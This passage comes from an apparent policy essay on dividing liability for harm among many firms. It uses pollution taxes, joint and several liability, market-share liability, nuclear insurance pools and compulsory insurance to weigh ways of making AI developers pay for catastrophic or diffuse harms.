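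The schemes worked less well when players differed. *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents* (Spraggon, 2003) found that in six sessions with unequal players, groups could still reach the target, but with substantial inefficiency and inequality. Suppose two firms must prevent 20 units of harm between them. Each further unit costs a firm more to prevent than the last, and any given amount costs the second firm four times as much as the first. The total cost is lowest, at 160, if the first firm prevents 16 units and the second prevents 4, but it rises to 250 if they prevent 10 each. A regulator who saw only the total harm prevented would think both outcomes equally good.

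Firms may also collude. *Tradable Permits Under Threat to Manage Nonpoint Source Pollution* (Ali, Le Grusse and Rio, 2008) concludes from several experiments that ambient schemes work but that combined taxes and subsidies can lead people to prevent too much pollution. In the five-firm example, each unit prevented below the target earns every firm a subsidy of 10, or 50 for the group. If the firms cooperate, they will therefore prevent all their pollution, even though the last units cost nearly 20 each to prevent and do only 10 of damage. The state would pay them 2,500 for this. Keeping the tax but dropping the subsidy would remove this incentive.

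These experiments are encouraging for a small industry, but they show little about one with hundreds of firms. The players also learned the exact total after every round, whereas AI developers and their regulators have no such number for the risk of catastrophe.

### A tax that is only a threat

A regulator may not have to collect the tax. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson and Wu, 2003 working paper, published as an article in 2006) proposes first letting polluters try to meet the target voluntarily. If they fail, the regulator studies their costs and imposes a permanent ambient tax. When the threat of the tax is enough to make polluters meet the target, the regulator never has to do that expensive research.

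The details of the tax matter because firms may choose to do nothing in the first year, before it begins. In the five-firm example, suppose the tax would apply to every unit above the target of 50. A firm that did nothing in the first year would save 50. Once the tax began, all the firms would meet the target and owe nothing, so they would pay no penalty for the delay.

The regulator can prevent this by taxing every unit above 49 while keeping the target at 50. Each firm would then owe 10 a year forever if the tax came in. At an interest rate of 10%, that equals paying 100 today, more than the 50 it could save by doing nothing.

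But the lower cutoff creates a new problem. To avoid the tax, each firm is now willing to prevent up to about 10.4 units. One firm could exploit this by preventing only 8.2 and relying on the other four to make up the difference. All five might also do nothing, because no firm would clean up the whole lake alone.

Segerson and Wu show that a retroactive tax would solve both problems. If the firms missed the target, they would also owe tax for the first year, so the regulator could set the cutoff at 50 again and each firm would have reason to prevent exactly ten units. Most taxes aren't retroactive, though, and firms would probably challenge a retroactive one in court. Ali and colleagues object that studying each polluter may be too expensive or even impossible, in which case the regulator couldn't carry out its threat. They would start with a deliberately high tax rate and let firms trade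 pollution permits, so that the regulator could infer the cost of prevention from the market price of a permit.

A government could make a similar threat to AI developers, such as requiring all of them to get licenses if voluntary measures failed. It would need to define failure clearly and tell every developer the definition in advance. Otherwise, each developer could argue that the industry had done enough.

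### How courts divide the harm

Courts usually act after harm has occurred, and they often have to divide liability for it among several parties. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) argues that existing law can handle most AI cases, but lists who owes what share as one of four remaining gaps.

Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the parties responsible. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, give the example of a victim who loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault. A rich defendant is also 1% at fault, and a poorer one is 98% at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. If each defendant owed only its own share, the rich one would pay $1,000, and the victim would have to seek the rest from the poorer one.

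Juries might change their findings to avoid such lopsided results. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 199 Americans who acted as jurors in cases involving generative AI. Explaining the rule rarely changed how they divided the fault. A bigger problem was that 36% blamed the AI system itself, which can't pay. When these jurors learned this, they often moved some of the AI's share to the user or the victim instead of the company. To reduce what such shifts would cost victims, Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI carelessly.

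The Future of Life Institute's draft state law, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would apply joint and several liability throughout the AI supply chain. A second draft, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Ramakrishnan, by contrast, offers a qualified defence of negligence, the ordinary rule under which a company pays only if it was careless.

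A negligence rule can avoid collecting the damage several times over. Suppose a court in the five-firm example makes only the firms that prevented fewer than ten units pay. If four firms comply and the fifth does nothing, the fifth owes the full remaining damage of 600, though it saved only 50 by not complying. Each firm therefore has a strong reason to comply, and the victims receive exactly what they lost.

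This works because the court can see how careful each firm was, whereas Holmström's team members can't see one another's effort. Frontier AI developers reveal much less about how careful they are. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues warn in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that secrecy about safety measures and tests makes it hard to establish liability when something goes wrong. Audits and well-kept logs would therefore make lawsuits more useful, even if the auditors had no power to punish.

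#### Market-share liability

Sometimes victims can't show whose product hurt them. From the 1940s until 1971, many pregnant American women took a drug called DES to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters developed cancer years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few families could prove which company's pills the mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let the daughters sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company had to pay in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove it hadn't made the pills in question.

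Charging each company a share of every claim equal to its share of sales is roughly fair over many cases. If 1,000 people each lost $100,000, a company with 20% of sales probably caused about 200 of the injuries, or $20 million of harm. It would pay 20% of every claim, which also comes to $20 million.

But the rule gives companies little reason to make a safer product. If the company had halved the danger of its own pills, total harm would have fallen from $100 million to $90 million, and its payment from $20 million to $18 million. It would have saved $2 million, only a fifth of the harm it prevented, as in the example where five firms split the bill.

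Market share was a fairer measure of responsibility for DES, because the companies sold essentially the same drug. AI models differ a great deal, and an unpopular model with weak filters could be misused more than a popular one with strong filters. Market share would be a fairer measure for AI if many developers used the same faulty component and nobody could tell whose version had caused the harm.

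### The nuclear industry's shared bill

American nuclear operators have agreed in advance to help pay for one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each site carries $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of the country's roughly 95 reactors must all contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. These retrospective premiums, which no accident has yet triggered, would raise roughly $15 billion.

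The arrangement gives victims far more money than one operator's insurance would, but it does little to punish carelessness. If an accident cost $10 billion, insurance would pay the first $500 million and each reactor's owner, including the one at fault, would owe about $100 million. An operator's stronger reasons to be careful are that it could lose a very expensive reactor and that the regulator could close its other plants.

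In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes a stricter version for AI. A developer that caused a catastrophe would first pay everything it could, and its rivals would cover the rest. If it could pay $100 billion towards damage of $300 billion, its rivals would owe $200 billion. Friedman would divide that sum according to how risky each rival was, using a formula based on measures such as computing power, number of parameters and revenue.

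Requiring the responsible developer to pay first removes much of the temptation to rely on others. But Friedman concedes that it may be unwise to bankrupt a company that is close to a safety breakthrough, or whose staff and technology might end up with someone less careful. In such cases, the other developers could lend it the money instead.

Shared liability of this kind wouldn't directly change what a careless developer stands to lose, since it can already lose everything it owns. The added incentive comes entirely from its rivals, who would have a reason to watch it and to share safety tools with it. The rivals would need access to its private information and permission to act together, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law. The formula also measures a developer's size better than its care, so a developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe the same share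 as before.

Even the whole industry might not be able to pay for the harm. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. Ten developers worth $500 billion each could in principle cover Katrina's damage 40 times over, but less than a third of the pandemic's cost. They would also have to sell their assets just as an AI disaster was destroying much of their value.

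*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds as an additional source of money. Investors who buy these bonds receive interest but lose some or all of their capital if a specified disaster happens. The bonds could draw on much more money than insurers have, though investors would first want a convincing estimate of the risk.

### The case for compulsory insurance

An insurer charges for risk before anything goes wrong, so a developer could save money every year by becoming safer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Trout argues that governments should require frontier developers to insure against certain catastrophes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but says the company did not fund the research.

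Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else will pay for the damage. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer prevents more accidents than the cover encourages. Insurers can inspect customers, charge risky ones more, refuse cover to those without basic safeguards and pay for safety research.

Trout expects this to help most with rare disasters. Customers already punish developers for everyday errors, and ordinary business insurance probably covers most of the losses those errors cause. But that insurance usually excludes events such as nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Competition also gives developers little reason to spend money guarding against disasters that may never happen.

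Trout expected the main problem to be that developers couldn't pay for the harm they caused, but concluded otherwise. It seems a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, although in 2025 some start-ups probably couldn't. Insurance would help more by providing an institution that studied the risks and wasn't racing to develop the technology.

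A badly designed requirement would achieve little, so Trout sets several conditions:

| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| Include only the few developers at the frontier | The insurer can study each of them closely |
| Name the catastrophic risks and forbid exclusions | Insurers would otherwise leave out the worst dangers |
| Require at least about $2 billion of cover | The insurer has enough at stake to investigate before an accident |
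| Ban insurers that a developer owns and that cover only that developer | They would do little to restrain their owner |
| Accept only insurers with strong financial ratings | They must be able to pay, and to resist pressure to charge too little |

Ordinary insurers might not offer such cover. Trout's conversations with them suggest they would charge an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the maximum payout for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. That is $18 million to $30 million a year for $300 million of cover, whereas typical cyber insurance for the same amount would cost at most $1.5 million. Cover above about $500 million might be unavailable.

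Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price. A mutual's members would pay for one another's disasters, so they would have reason to insist on good safeguards. Developers could also lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators do to their inspection body.

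The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant happened even though nuclear operators already had liability insurance from a pool of ordinary insurers. Operators later formed a mutual insurer, which covers only companies that accept peer inspections. Trout takes this as evidence that mutuals are better than ordinary insurers at preventing accidents, but other reforms also followed the accident, so the effect of mutuals is hard to isolate.

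#### Can insurers price the risk?

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. Trout replies that insurers have often coped with risks they recognised but couldn't measure well. In 2017, two large cyberattacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims on American cyber policies came to only 32% of premiums that year. Insurers did much worse with dangers they had overlooked. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and got through Covid-19 fairly well, but property insurers hadn't recognised their exposure and suffered heavy losses.

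Cyber insurers also protected themselves by excluding many extreme events from coverage, which Trout's plan would forbid. An insurer of frontier developers would probably have to base its prices on simple facts, such as how widely a company's models are used. Trout accepts that such pricing would do little to reward careful developers but thinks it might still discourage all developers from expanding too quickly.

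Strict liability would fit Trout's plan better than negligence would. If developers pay only when they fall below the industry's usual standard, an insurer that covers all of them can keep claims down by keeping that standard low. It would also have a reason to oppose safety research that might raise the standard. Strict liability removes this incentive because the insurer must pay for accidents whether or not the developer was careful.

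The required cover would also be tiny compared with the worst disasters. For the developer with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an insurer covering up to $2 billion would expect to lose only $20 million, one five-thousandth of the expected damage. The insurer might still demand useful precautions, since many safeguards reduce both moderate and extreme risks, but it wouldn't pay for all the prevention the public would want.

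### Applying a group charge to AI

An ambient tax requires someone to measure the industry's total harm regularly. For catastrophic risk, that harm could stay at zero for years and then rise enormously. A tax on actual harm would collect nothing in the years before a catastrophe, however reckless the developers were. Insurers can charge developers before any harm occurs, but they have to estimate each developer's risk, which is the information the ambient tax was supposed to make unnecessary.

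A regulator could tax near misses instead, but this would discourage developers from reporting them. Suppose ten developers each had to pay $1 million for every break-in by any company's AI agents. A developer that reported one would cost the industry $10 million, so its rivals would have a reason to keep it quiet. The regulator would need to count break-ins using sources other than the developers, such as reports from victims.

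The idea fits some everyday harms much better, such as scams that use cloned voices. Banks can add up what customers lose to these scams, even though nobody can trace most of the voices to a particular company's model. If each developer paid a charge whenever total losses exceeded a target, it would have a reason to make its own tools harder to abuse. The total would also depend on how many criminals were active, just as pollution in a lake depends on the rain, so the regulator would have to adjust the target.

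A group charge works less well when harm depends on the weakest safeguards. If criminals always use the model with the weakest filters, the other developers can't reduce their bills by improving their own filters. They can only press that model's developer to improve it or help pay for the improvements, and they can do very little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Careful developers might reasonably object to paying for harm that careless ones cause. The regulator could give a discount to developers that pass an independent audit and charge the others more. Developers outside the country's reach are a harder problem. Like DNA companies that don't screen their orders, they could undercut their competitors, and some of the harm would move to models the tax doesn't cover.
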